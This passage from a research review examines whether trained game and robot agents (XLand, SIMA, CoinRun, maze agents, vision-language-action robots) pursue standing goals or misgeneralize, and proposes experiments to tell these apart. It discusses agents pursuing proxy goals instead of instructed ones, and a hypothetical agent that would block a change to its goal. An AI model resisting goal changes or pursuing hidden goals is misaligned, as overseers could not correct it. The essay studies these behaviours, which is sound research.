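If the agent really was avoiding conflict, it may have learned to do so in other games, where fighting a strong opponent over an object wastes time, and then carried the habit over to a game where it made no difference. Stooke and colleagues likewise attribute the behavior to the changing mix of training tasks, because the saved copies had never trained against each other. Such a habit would be goal-independent behavior, but not a standing goal as defined, since the agent gave up no reward for it.

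Other results make it less likely that the agents have a general drive to avoid conflict. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, a player earned reward for holding a sphere unless the opponent's sphere countered it. The opponent always went for the yellow sphere. The fifth-generation agent could have countered this without a fight by holding the purple sphere, but it took the yellow sphere from its opponent and tried to keep it.

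Stooke and colleagues also built a version of Chicken, a game in which each player either cooperates or tries to dominate. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both try, neither gets anything. Against copies of itself, the agent cooperated more as training went on. Against copies from very early in training, it dominated more. The researchers suggest that cooperation is harder with a less capable partner. A policy that had learned what tends to earn reward against each kind of partner would explain this difference, whereas a simple standing goal of cooperating or of dominating would not.

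### Changing the goal partway through

Stooke and colleagues also tested whether a previous goal has any lasting effect. They took 500 test tasks whose goals each had a single predicate, such as being near a certain object, and lengthened the episodes from the usual 900 steps to 1,350. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, which didn't count toward its score, and a different goal for the remaining 900. The other players stood still. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tasks but reset the agent's memory when the goal changed.

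The two scores were nearly identical, even though goals never changed during an episode in training. This is good evidence that the agent doesn't keep pursuing its old goal for long. If it had spent even 90 steps on the old goal, it would have lost up to a tenth of the time available for the new one.

The network's design helps explain the result. Its memory never receives the goal, so the old goal can affect the agent later only through what it has seen and done, for example through the object it is still carrying. Stooke and colleagues say that this separation is "arguably" why the agent adapts so easily. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about agents whose memory includes their instructions.

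The equal scores are also slightly puzzling. An agent that has spent 450 steps in a room should have some idea of where things are, and so have an advantage over one whose memory has just been erased. Perhaps it remembers too little to help, or the goals were easy enough without memory. A small gain from memory could also have canceled a small loss from switching goals. We can't tell which of these happened from the average score.

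Above all, the experiment can't show whether the agent would resist a change of goal. The new goal replaced the old one in the agent's input without warning, and the agent had no way to prevent it. An agent that would have blocked the change if it could would therefore have behaved the same way afterward as one that was indifferent to it. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to let the agent foresee the change and give it a chance to interfere.

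### How the network represents success

The agent receives no signal when its goal is met, yet it often stops at the right moment. Stooke and colleagues looked inside the network to see whether it represented being in a rewarding state.

The researchers recorded the network's activity at 180,000 moments of play on the test tasks and arranged the recordings on a map of 900 points, with similar patterns close together. Then they checked whether a property, such as the agent holding an object, was concentrated in certain parts of the map. They counted a property as represented if a recording's position on the map predicted whether the property was true at that moment with at least 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

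Being in a rewarding state met this standard, and so did being in one while the network predicted all the relevant facts correctly. The network did not represent the truth of every predicate in the goal, which suggests that it mainly tracks the option it is currently pursuing.

The network therefore contains something like "my goal is met" that applies across many different goals. We would expect such a representation whether or not the agent had one constant goal of satisfying whatever goal it was given. Training encouraged it, because one part of the network was explicitly trained to predict whether the predicates in the goal were true, and another part had to estimate future reward. An agent also needs to recognize success to know when to stop searching.

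The representation also may not cause the agent to stop. Stooke and colleagues noticed a similar pattern of activity in the episodes with the yellow sphere and the missing ramp, which they call a "content" state. In the puzzle with three cubes, the agent stopped moving the cubes once they were in the right place, but neither its internal state nor its estimate of future reward indicated the "content" state. The agent may have recognized the solution in some way that the map and the estimate didn't capture, or it may have stopped for another reason. The analysis only matched patterns of activity to situations. An experimenter could test whether the "content" pattern makes the agent stop by artificially producing it while the goal is unmet.

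### Later agents that have to explore

Experimenting was central to the task for a 2023 successor called AdA (short for adaptive agent). According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the paper by Bauer and colleagues introducing it, AdA adapts to new 3D problems about as quickly as humans do. It does this by exploring worlds with unfamiliar dynamics, through what the paper calls "on-the-fly hypothesis-driven exploration", and then efficiently using what it has learned.

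Bauer and colleagues attribute this ability to a large and varied set of tasks that rewarded learning within the task, a network with a large attention-based memory, and an automatic curriculum that favored tasks at the limit of what the agent could do. They don't list self reward-play as a cause. AdA therefore supports the view that a wide range of tasks can teach an agent to experiment because experimenting helps. It doesn't show that the throwing in the 2021 agents had the same cause, since those agents had a different network and different training.

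Researchers have since built XLand-MiniGrid, a fast two-dimensional version of XLand. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's input includes neither the goal nor the rules of the world. The agent sees a small area in front of it and gets a single reward at the end of the episode if it has met the goal. *ARM-FM* (2025) gives an example where putting a blue pyramid near a purple square creates a red circle, which the agent must then move to a green goal. The agent has to discover all of this by trial and error.

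In this setting, an agent's early behavior has to be much the same whatever its goal is, because it doesn't yet know the goal. This similarity doesn't show that the agent has a standing goal. An agent without a goal input might also learn to try the most common goals first. If most training tasks involved holding something, for example, picking up the nearest object would be a sensible first move, and an observer could easily mistake it for a liking for objects.

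*ARM-FM* lists an "EmptyGoal" among its goals, a placeholder that is never satisfied. A trained agent given this goal could never earn a reward, and its behavior would show what it does by default. To look for a standing goal, an experimenter could then vary how often each goal came up in training. If the default behavior changed to match those frequencies, it would be the agent's guess about its task, but if it stayed the same, it would need another explanation.

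## How game agents fill in incomplete instructions

An XLand goal lists the exact facts that must hold, but an instruction in ordinary language leaves most of a task open. "Get wood" doesn't specify which tree to cut, how to reach it, what the agent may use up along the way, or how much wood is enough. The agent fills these gaps with default choices encoded in its weights. Because it uses the same defaults for many different instructions, some of its behavior is goal-independent, and an observer could mistake that behavior for the pursuit of a standing goal.

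Agents that play video games get their defaults from three main sources. An agent that learns by imitating people tends to do what they most often did in similar scenes. One that learns from reward tends to do whatever earned reward most easily, which depends partly on any reward shaping. An agent built on a language model can guess what the person giving the instruction probably wants. DeepMind's SIMA 1 relied almost entirely on imitation, while its successor, SIMA 2, draws on all three sources.

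### SIMA 1 without its instructions

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA 1, an agent that sees the same screen as a human player, receives a written instruction, and controls the game by keyboard and mouse. It learned to predict what human players did next in recordings from commercial games and research environments, and received no reward from the games.

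For some recordings, one person gave instructions while another played. For others, someone played freely and then wrote instructions that matched what they had done. The second method resembles hindsight relabeling, and the label leaves a lot out. If a player cut down a tree to build a bridge and labeled the clip "cut down the tree", the agent would also learn from the player's choice of tree, but wouldn't learn why they chose it.

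To find out how much SIMA 1's success depended on language, Abi Raad and colleagues trained another agent without instructions and tested it on the same tasks, again without instructions. On average, SIMA 1 did 67% better than specialist agents that were each trained on a single environment. The agent without language reached just above 30% of the specialists' level, according to a chart in Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024). On a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for SIMA 1 and 60% for experienced human players. The researchers trained only one copy of the agent without language, but its deficit was statistically significant in every environment.

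An agent can sometimes succeed without an instruction because the scene reveals the task. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, which suggest "cut the carrot on the cutting board". They recommend testing several instructions from the same starting point. Newer agents may still rely on such cues. *RoboFollow* (2026), a test of whether robot policies follow instructions, found that performance fell sharply after minimal changes to the scene or the wording.

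Without language instructions, the agent behaves in an "appropriate but aimless manner", according to Google DeepMind. For example, it might gather resources, "a frequent behavior", instead of walking to the instructed location. Human players gathered wood and minerals because many of these games require them for tools and buildings. An agent that imitates those players can copy the gathering without having any use for the resources. So although acquiring resources is a standard example of an instrumental subgoal, the gathering alone doesn't show that the agent has one.

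Without an instruction, an agent that imitates how often players chose each action should behave differently from one with a standing goal. Suppose that players who faced a tree and an open path cut the tree 60% of the time and took the path otherwise. Imitation training pushes the agent's probabilities toward those frequencies, so the agent should also cut the tree about 60% of the time. An agent that wanted wood and chose reliably would cut the tree nearly every time, because even a weak preference determines the choice when no goal is supplied. If the agent's frequencies were close to the players', imitation would be the better explanation.

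A stronger test would be to retrain the agent on recordings with half as much gathering. If its gathering fell in proportion, we would have little reason to suspect a standing goal. We would have more reason to suspect one if the agent found ways of reaching wood that no player had shown it. The published description mentions only that gathering was frequent, which fits the frequency effect but doesn't rule out a weak preference.

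People also lost points on these tasks because of their own defaults. The judges failed any player who did something irrelevant first, and some of the experts opened the starship menu first when told to recharge a mining beam. Opening the menu by default doesn't imply that they had a standing goal of opening menus.

### Turning down the default

The agent without language is a separate network, so its behavior doesn't directly show what SIMA 1 would do with a blank instruction. But SIMA 1 does calculate its own default. At each step it scores the possible actions with the instruction and again without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

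final score = score with instruction + w × (score with instruction − score without it),

where w sets the strength of the effect. This method is called classifier-free guidance. In three research environments, SIMA 1 did noticeably worse without it, though still better than the agent that had no language at all.

Suppose SIMA 1 is standing by a tree and the instruction is "go to the ship". With the instruction, walking scores 1.5 and chopping scores 1. Without it, walking scores 0.5 and chopping scores 2, because players near trees usually chopped them. If w is 1, the final scores are 2.5 for walking and 0 for chopping. In a choice between these two actions, the probability of walking rises from 62% to 92%.

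Guidance does not change how an agent fills the gaps in an instruction, however. If there are two trees, the instruction "get wood" may raise the score of both by the same amount. The agent then keeps the players' habit of choosing the left one, however large w is. So an agent can become much more obedient while keeping all its defaults for what instructions leave out.

SIMA 1 already computes scores without an instruction, so researchers could also run an easy version of the empty-goal test by letting it act on those scores alone.

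### SIMA 2's training and success rates

The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a successor built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model Gemini. Most of the agent's gameplay training data again came from human players. The SIMA Team mixed this data with material from Gemini's original training to preserve the model's existing abilities.

Recordings of play contain no reasoning and little conversation with a user, so the SIMA Team selected a fairly small number of successful examples and had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write reasoning and dialogue that fitted the actions. SIMA 2 learned to produce similar text as it plays. Its explanations are therefore weak evidence about its goals, because it learned from plausible reconstructions of players' reasons, which may have differed from their real reasons.

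The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. Each task combined a starting point in a game, an instruction, and a program that checked for success. Contractors explored random game states and suggested tasks, and the researchers removed those that a person couldn't finish within the time limit. SIMA 2 received a reward for completing a task or for correctly answering a question about its surroundings. Some tasks also had shaped rewards to make the agent follow instructions better and be easier to control. These rewards could have changed the agent's defaults, but the SIMA Team doesn't specify which behavior earned them.

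SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's average success rate in the games it trained on and came close to experienced players who had the same time limits. A TechCrunch article reposted as *SIMA 2 playing different games* gives success rates of 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for humans, so doubling would put SIMA 2 at around 62%. SIMA 1's scores here aren't comparable with its 2024 results because the SIMA Team made the tests much harder.

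SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in two games that neither had trained on. It completed 26 of 50 kinds of task in a version of Minecraft, while SIMA 1 completed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders. First-time players succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and about 32% of a sample from ASKA, a Viking survival game.

Without gameplay training, the original Gemini Flash-Lite model succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on their prompts. SIMA 2 may get its guesses about the user from Gemini, but it needed the gameplay training to act on them.

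### Guessing, asking and obeying two instructions at once

When a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red house and went there. It also took an ax emoji followed by a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. Both requests are indirect but fairly clear, so they test comprehension more than what the agent does by default when an instruction leaves something out.

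Another demonstration used a less specific instruction. The user drew a tree and asked SIMA 2 to find an object of that kind and "interact with it in an appropriate way". SIMA 2 found a tree and chopped it down, though it could have climbed it or just walked up to it. Players chop a lot of trees in survival games, reinforcement learning may have rewarded chopping, and a language model would probably predict that a player wants wood. Any of these three sources could explain the action, so the demonstration can't show which were responsible.

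SIMA 2 can also ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, which leaves the choice to the user. The SIMA Team doesn't report how often SIMA 2 asks or which ambiguities it overlooks. If an agent asked about most ambiguous requests but never about those it could interpret as a reason to visit a yellow sphere, we might suspect that it preferred that interpretation.

The SIMA Team also tried a simple case of conflicting instructions. The user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you" and then gave ordinary commands. The agent went left when told to go right and stayed on the ground when told to jump. For this demonstration, SIMA 2 worked with Gemini Pro, which monitored the game at a slower pace, kept a written summary and sent instructions to SIMA 2. SIMA 2 alone mostly follows the immediate instruction.

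The agent was obeying the first command, but someone who started watching after it was given might conclude that the agent had a standing goal of defying its user. To tell whether an agent with memory has a standing goal, an experimenter therefore has to know everything it has been told, or erase its memory first.

### Doing nothing after finishing

The instruction "Get wood" doesn't specify what the agent should do once it has the wood. An agent trained to imitate human players might carry on as a player would, perhaps by cutting another tree. The SIMA Team therefore added periods of inaction to the training examples that include written reasoning, so that SIMA 2 would learn to stay still after completing a task. When SIMA 2 later practices on tasks generated by Gemini, part of its score depends on avoiding unnecessary actions.

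The tests check for this in several ways:

- On some tasks, the on-screen text that signals success must remain visible for several seconds. If the instruction is to open a menu, for example, an agent that opens it and immediately closes it fails.
- A subset of tasks limits how many actions the agent may take after it has finished.
- Other tasks give a series of instructions, each one arriving when the agent completes the last, and the agent must complete them all.

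The SIMA Team uses stillness to judge whether the agent recognizes that it has finished and whether a user could easily give it another task. Stillness is weaker evidence about standing goals, because the test requires the agent to stay still and SIMA 2 was trained to do so. An agent that mildly liked chopping trees could have learned to wait, as could one that didn't. A pass shows only that any competing inclination was too weak to override this training during the test.

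A failure is also ambiguous, because an agent that keeps chopping may still be pursuing the goal it was given, not having noticed that it has enough wood, or may be continuing out of habit. To distinguish these from a standing goal, the researchers could record what the agent does when it fails to stay still. If it continued what it had just been doing, poor recognition of success would be a good explanation. If it went to the nearest tree after tasks as different as opening a map, crossing a bridge and answering a question, it would be more reasonable to suspect that it is drawn to trees.

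SIMA 2's short memory would help with a longer version of this test. The experimenter could give it unrelated instructions until every mention of wood had dropped out of its memory, and then leave it alone in a forest for ten minutes. If it started gathering wood, it couldn't be continuing an old assignment. But it could still be copying players' habits, so the experimenter would also have to set up the game so that gathering wood put the agent at a disadvantage.

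### Wood for a fence

Suppose a user tells a SIMA-like agent to "get wood" while standing beside an unfinished fence. The fence needs four more posts, each made from one log. In the recordings, players usually collected about ten logs before moving on. During reinforcement learning, the program that checked for success counted the task as complete once the agent had one log, and a shaped reward favored finishing quickly.

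An experimenter can use the number of logs the agent collects to guess where its default came from, then test the guess by changing one possible source at a time.

| Source of the default | Logs collected | Change that should alter the number |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | About ten | Retrain on players who usually stop at five |
| Reward | One | Retrain with a check that requires three logs |
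| Guess about the user | Four | Remove two more posts from the fence |

The changes are necessary because different sources can produce the same behavior. An agent that stops at one log might be reading "get wood" literally, uninfluenced by the reward. Players in the recordings might also have counted the missing posts, so imitation alone would produce four logs. The experimenter could avoid this by giving the agent a purpose that never came up in the recordings, such as the user wanting to give a log to each of her six cousins. If the agent then collected six, the language model's understanding of the user would be the best explanation.

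The agent's choice of wood is also evidence of what shaped its behavior. If a check only tests for a log in the inventory, the agent could pass by pulling a post out of the fence. Most players would never do that, and neither would an agent that had correctly guessed what the user wanted, so doing it would suggest that the reward shaped the behavior.

If the agent had a standing goal of having wood, we would expect it to gather more than the task calls for, even when this interferes with its next task. Suppose the user then says "go to the ship" and the agent stops at every tree on the way. Players may have done this too, so a clearer test would have the trees away from the path and a time limit. If the agent still went to the trees and regularly reached the ship late, none of the three defaults would easily explain it.

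### Longer tasks and newer tests

SIMA 2 was still the version described in *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026). Moufarek and Bolton plan further research in EVE Online, a space game with a continuing economy and thousands of players, starting with an offline copy. They want agents to plan over weeks, months or even years. An instruction for a task that long would leave far more for the agent to fill in than "get wood" does.

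Other Google researchers have tried a much longer task than SIMA's. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), they gave four agents one instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, and no roles or plan. The agents controlled their players by writing programs. They divided up the work, kept shared notes and recovered each other's belongings after deaths. They won after about 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

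According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, each agent settled into a role, such as making tools or gathering food and supplies. These were general coding agents, not built for Minecraft, so their choices probably came more from the language model's general knowledge than from recordings of players. Tools and food both help the team reach the dragon, so neither role implies a standing goal. A better test would give the same team a new task that didn't require food and see whether the food gatherer kept gathering it.

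Several tests from 2026 vary how much an instruction leaves out, though they use phones and software tools instead of games. *AmbiBench* (2026) gave phone agents instructions at four levels of clarity. The agent AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Another agent that couldn't ask questions also completed none of the ambiguous tasks, while some weaker agents did better because they could ask. When the user has particular requirements in mind, asking evidently works better than relying on defaults.

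*AM-Bench* (2026) includes six incomplete versions of each of 48 office and programming tasks. It also gives the agent distractor tools, some of which offer alternative goals. In one task, the full instruction names the authoritative source for a sales report, while an incomplete version refers only to the available sources. Comparing the two versions shows which source an agent uses by default.

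*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents that maintain software systems. It varies how clearly the instruction conveys the intention and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the correct safe action the same. It scores acting on the wrong target separately from doing more than the task required, and requests for clarification separately from refusals. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong target. Cues about potential damage had only a weak effect on the agents' behavior.

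The same scoring would work for the instruction "get wood". It would distinguish between an agent that cuts the wrong tree, one that cuts too many trees, and one that asks first.

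## Agents that ignore or misread the goal input

An agent can also fail when its instruction is complete and clear. Suppose a robot trains in two kitchens, where the instruction is always "pick up the soup" in the first and always "pick up the butter" in the second. A robot that ignored its instructions could still succeed every time by fetching soup in the first kitchen and butter in the second. Because the scene s already determines the goal g, the best policy π(a | s, g) earns no more in training than the best policy π(a | s), which has no goal input. A robot that ignores its instructions would fail only when the pairing changes, for example when someone asks for butter in the first kitchen.

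If one training episode in fifty swapped the two instructions, a robot that ignored them would lose 2% of its reward. Whether that loss is enough to make the robot learn to use the instruction depends on how much harder using the instruction is to learn than recognizing the kitchen.

### Agents that trained on a single goal

The founding experiments on this kind of failure used agents without a goal input. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging competently.

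The agent might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. To find out which, the researchers let it pass through the end wall, and it kept going all 114 times it got there. But its value function was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its value estimates. So the policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have mispredicted its behavior.

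The agent became much better at going for the coin when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The two groups' results differ slightly on whether the original agent responded to the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, while Shah and colleagues found that it scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

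Langosco and colleagues got a similar result in mazes. A mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Here, varying the cheese's position slightly during training was not enough, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Another mouse, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice was clearly wrong, since training had not settled whether color or shape mattered.

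The agent that hoarded keys comes closest to having a standing goal. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and the researchers then reversed the ratio. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a version of this game, explains why training might not correct this behavior. An agent that also values keys collects them a bit too early when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but it still opens chests, whereas it makes long detours when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

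However, the key collector sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. An agent that wanted to have keys would gain nothing from this, because it already had those keys. The key collector seems to have been drawn to anything that looked like a key, or to have mistaken the display for part of the maze.

### Following a partner that is wrong

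Shah and colleagues describe a failure that nobody had designed, in an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed every episode. The agent received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and unlike an XLand player, it could observe these rewards. During training, a partner that knew the order sometimes went ahead of it. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

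The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following despite the penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Training had never directly rewarded following, although it did include predicting the partner's position. The agent gave up a lot of reward to follow, which is consistent with a standing goal of staying with the partner. But every partner in training had used the right order, so the agent could also have learned to treat the partner's path as correct, without learning that a penalty meant the path was wrong. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

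In another of their experiments, an object stops being useful but remains available. In a small grid world, apples earned reward, monsters cost reward, and shields protected the agent from monsters but earned nothing. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen the world without monsters, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. An agent can therefore keep pursuing an instrumental subgoal after it stops being useful, at least if the agent never encountered that situation in training.

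### What a missing goal input changes

The agents in CoinRun, the mazes, and the keys and chests game had no goal input to ignore, and neither did the sphere agent, which had to infer the right order. Each had to learn one constant goal from its reward, and several goals fitted that reward equally well.

Adding an input that always said "coin" would not have helped the CoinRun agent, because a constant input carries no information. An input that said "coin" in some levels and "end of the level" in others would have helped only if the coin was sometimes elsewhere. XLand players had much more varied training, and when Stooke and colleagues changed the players' goals partway through an episode, the players pursued the new ones. So we can't assume XLand players share the CoinRun agent's problem.

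In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the prompt did include an instruction, which was to give the answer once all the values were known. The prompt also gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions like "j + o − 6", each with exactly two unknown variables. When asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" Every worked example had included a question before the answer, and Gopher followed that pattern instead of the instruction.

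Shah and colleagues count behavior as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents or desires that goal. By this definition, goal misgeneralization describes how a system behaves in a new situation and leaves open what causes the behavior.

### Several targets in one maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some square. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not learned only to go to the corner.

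Its choice depended partly on the layout. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the square where the routes split, predicted that choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance, which suggests that seeing the cheese nearby drew the agent toward it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. That is reasonable, though the three distances leave many of the agent's choices unexplained.

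About halfway through the network, the agent's view of the maze becomes 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Eleven of these track the position of the cheese. Replacing those eleven with copies from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes. Copies from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%. The channels therefore influenced the agent mainly by carrying the location of the cheese.

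The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage. When they set a single number in one channel to a large positive value, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This amounts to giving the network a goal input that it never had in training. But the agent was harder to steer to places far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the actual cheese also worked better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

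Mini and colleagues also computed how the network's activity changed when cheese was present. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. If the network had stored the strength of the agent's preference for each target as a single number, we would expect both adding and subtracting to work. The researchers could retarget the agent, but its preferences were spread over mechanisms that they could only partly adjust.

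### Robots that repeat the old task

Tests of robot policies in 2025 and 2026 are more directly relevant to agents that receive a goal. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers mostly train these models to imitate demonstrations, though *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some newer ones add reinforcement learning. The usual benchmark, LIBERO, is a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with barely visible changes in where the objects start.

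Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions. With instructions, OpenVLA-OFT (a tuned version of an open-source model) and π0.5 (from the company Physical Intelligence) succeeded on 92% to 99% of attempts in each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. Without them, the success rates were:

| Group of tasks | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83.2% | 68.2% |
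| Object | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Goal | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Long | 85.0% | 71.6% |

The exception is the Goal group. As *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains, its ten tasks have different goals but share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. A policy that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time, and both models scored almost exactly that. In the Spatial group, all ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where things start, so the instruction adds no information. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for π0, an earlier model. When every instruction was "do something", π0 succeeded on 2.2% of Goal tasks and on 29% to 43% of tasks in the other groups.

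Fei and colleagues also blanked the instructions, and they too found OpenVLA-OFT almost unaffected on the Object tasks. However, they report a significant drop only on the Long tasks, where Fang and colleagues' version still scored 85%. It is unclear why the results differ.

A clear instruction for a different task is a better test than a blank one, which may be unfamiliar to the model. When Fang and colleagues asked for a different task that was possible in the same scene, OpenVLA-OFT did the new task 0.4% of the time and the old one 78.6% of the time, while π0.5 did the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9%. Part of the problem was lack of skill, since many of the new tasks were unfamiliar. But when the researchers removed the old target object from some of the scenes, the average success rate of three models on the same new instructions rose from 20% to 40%, so the models were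 able to follow more of the instructions than they did with the old object in view.

Zhou and colleagues report that a model told to pick up the salad dressing made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". When they replaced the dressing with a soup can, the model picked up the soup, and when they left the spot empty, it closed its gripper on air.

A model that is insensitive to wording can seem to understand its instructions well. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions lowered the success of ten models by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. But when they changed which object the instruction named, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to keep doing the original task.

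These results may exaggerate the problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds that language influences the models' actions, and notes that LIBERO's short instructions and constrained scenes probably understate how much. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), two tests of robustness to wording gave conflicting results, so a model's score depends on how the tester changes the wording.

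### Using the instruction in the wrong way

A robot that goes to the wrong place may be ignoring its instruction or misreading it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated these possibilities by asking for a different object in a familiar scene, where that object stood somewhere other than its place in training. They recorded where the gripper first closed:

| Where the gripper closed | Interpretation | Models |
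|---|---|---|
| Where the scene's original target stood | It ignored the instruction | OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA, SmolVLA |
| Where the requested object stood in training | It used the instruction to recall a place | π0, π0-FAST, usually π0.5 |
| Where the requested object stood now | It found the object | None consistently |

The π models do use their goal input, but they respond to "butter" as something like "reach to the back left". In training, reaching for the butter and reaching to the back left were the same movement.

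π0.5 is the most interesting case because it sometimes found an object that had moved. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the network's attention, which measures how strongly it connects the bottle's name with each part of the image, moved with the bottle, but the arm still usually went to the old place. In π0.5, the instruction can affect movement directly or by changing how the network processes the image. The unaltered model reached the object in 29 of 200 trials with moved objects. It reached the object in 64 trials when the researchers blocked the direct route, and in none when they blocked the route through the image. In the original scenes, it reached the object in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the conflict between the two routes.

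One instruction therefore had two effects that pulled the arm in different directions. An observer could have mistaken the arm's unsuccessful effort for pursuit of a rival goal, but the conflict involved no outcome outside the instruction.

### Standing goal or memorized routine

The robots' fixed behavior looks much more like a set of memorized routines than a standing goal. A standing goal would aim at the same outcome everywhere, but OpenVLA-OFT goes for one object in one scene and another object in the next. It also doesn't adapt its behavior to keep reaching any particular outcome. An arm with the goal of grasping the salad dressing would have no reason to close on air, and it should follow the bottle when someone moves it. Zhou and colleagues found that π0 and the original OpenVLA failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 units.

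The game agents are stronger evidence of goals of their own. The CoinRun agent reached the right-hand end of levels it had never seen, and the mouse reached the corner of new mazes. Both could reach a fixed outcome by new means, which a memorized movement can't do. Reinforcement learning on thousands of different levels probably explains the difference, since no single sequence of movements would have worked on all of them. But these agents weren't given goals that varied, so nobody has shown that they would keep reaching the same outcome under different instructions.

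A modified CoinRun could test this. The agent would receive "coin" or "gem" as its goal input, and in training both objects would lie at the right-hand end, one above the other, so the agent would have to read its input to pick the correct one. The experimenter would then move both objects to the middle of the level. If the agent runs past them to the end under either instruction, it tends toward one outcome regardless of its input, and misses the supplied goal as a result. This would be much better evidence of a standing goal than any of the original experiments, though the agent might still just expect the objects to be at the end.

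### Does varying the goals solve the problem?

If training succeeds, varying goals independently of scenes stops an agent from ignoring its goal input. In LIBERO's Goal tasks, a policy that ignored its instruction would fail nine times in ten, while models trained on these tasks score about 98% with instructions. The pairing of scenes and goals matters more here than the type of training. A reinforcement learning agent in the two kitchens would gain as little from using its instructions as one that imitates demonstrations.

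Varying the goals during training doesn't ensure that the agent reads the input correctly. Each object in the Goal tasks also had a usual place, so an agent could still learn to treat "bowl" as a location. When Zhou and colleagues changed the positions in these tasks, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, and OpenVLA and π0 never did. Training would have to vary the positions as well as the goals. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate every feature that needs to vary, because so many features of the world stay fixed throughout training.

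Varying the goals also cannot remove a tendency to do something that helps with all of them. In the modified CoinRun, running right is useful whether the goal input is "coin" or "gem", so alternating the two would reinforce the habit.

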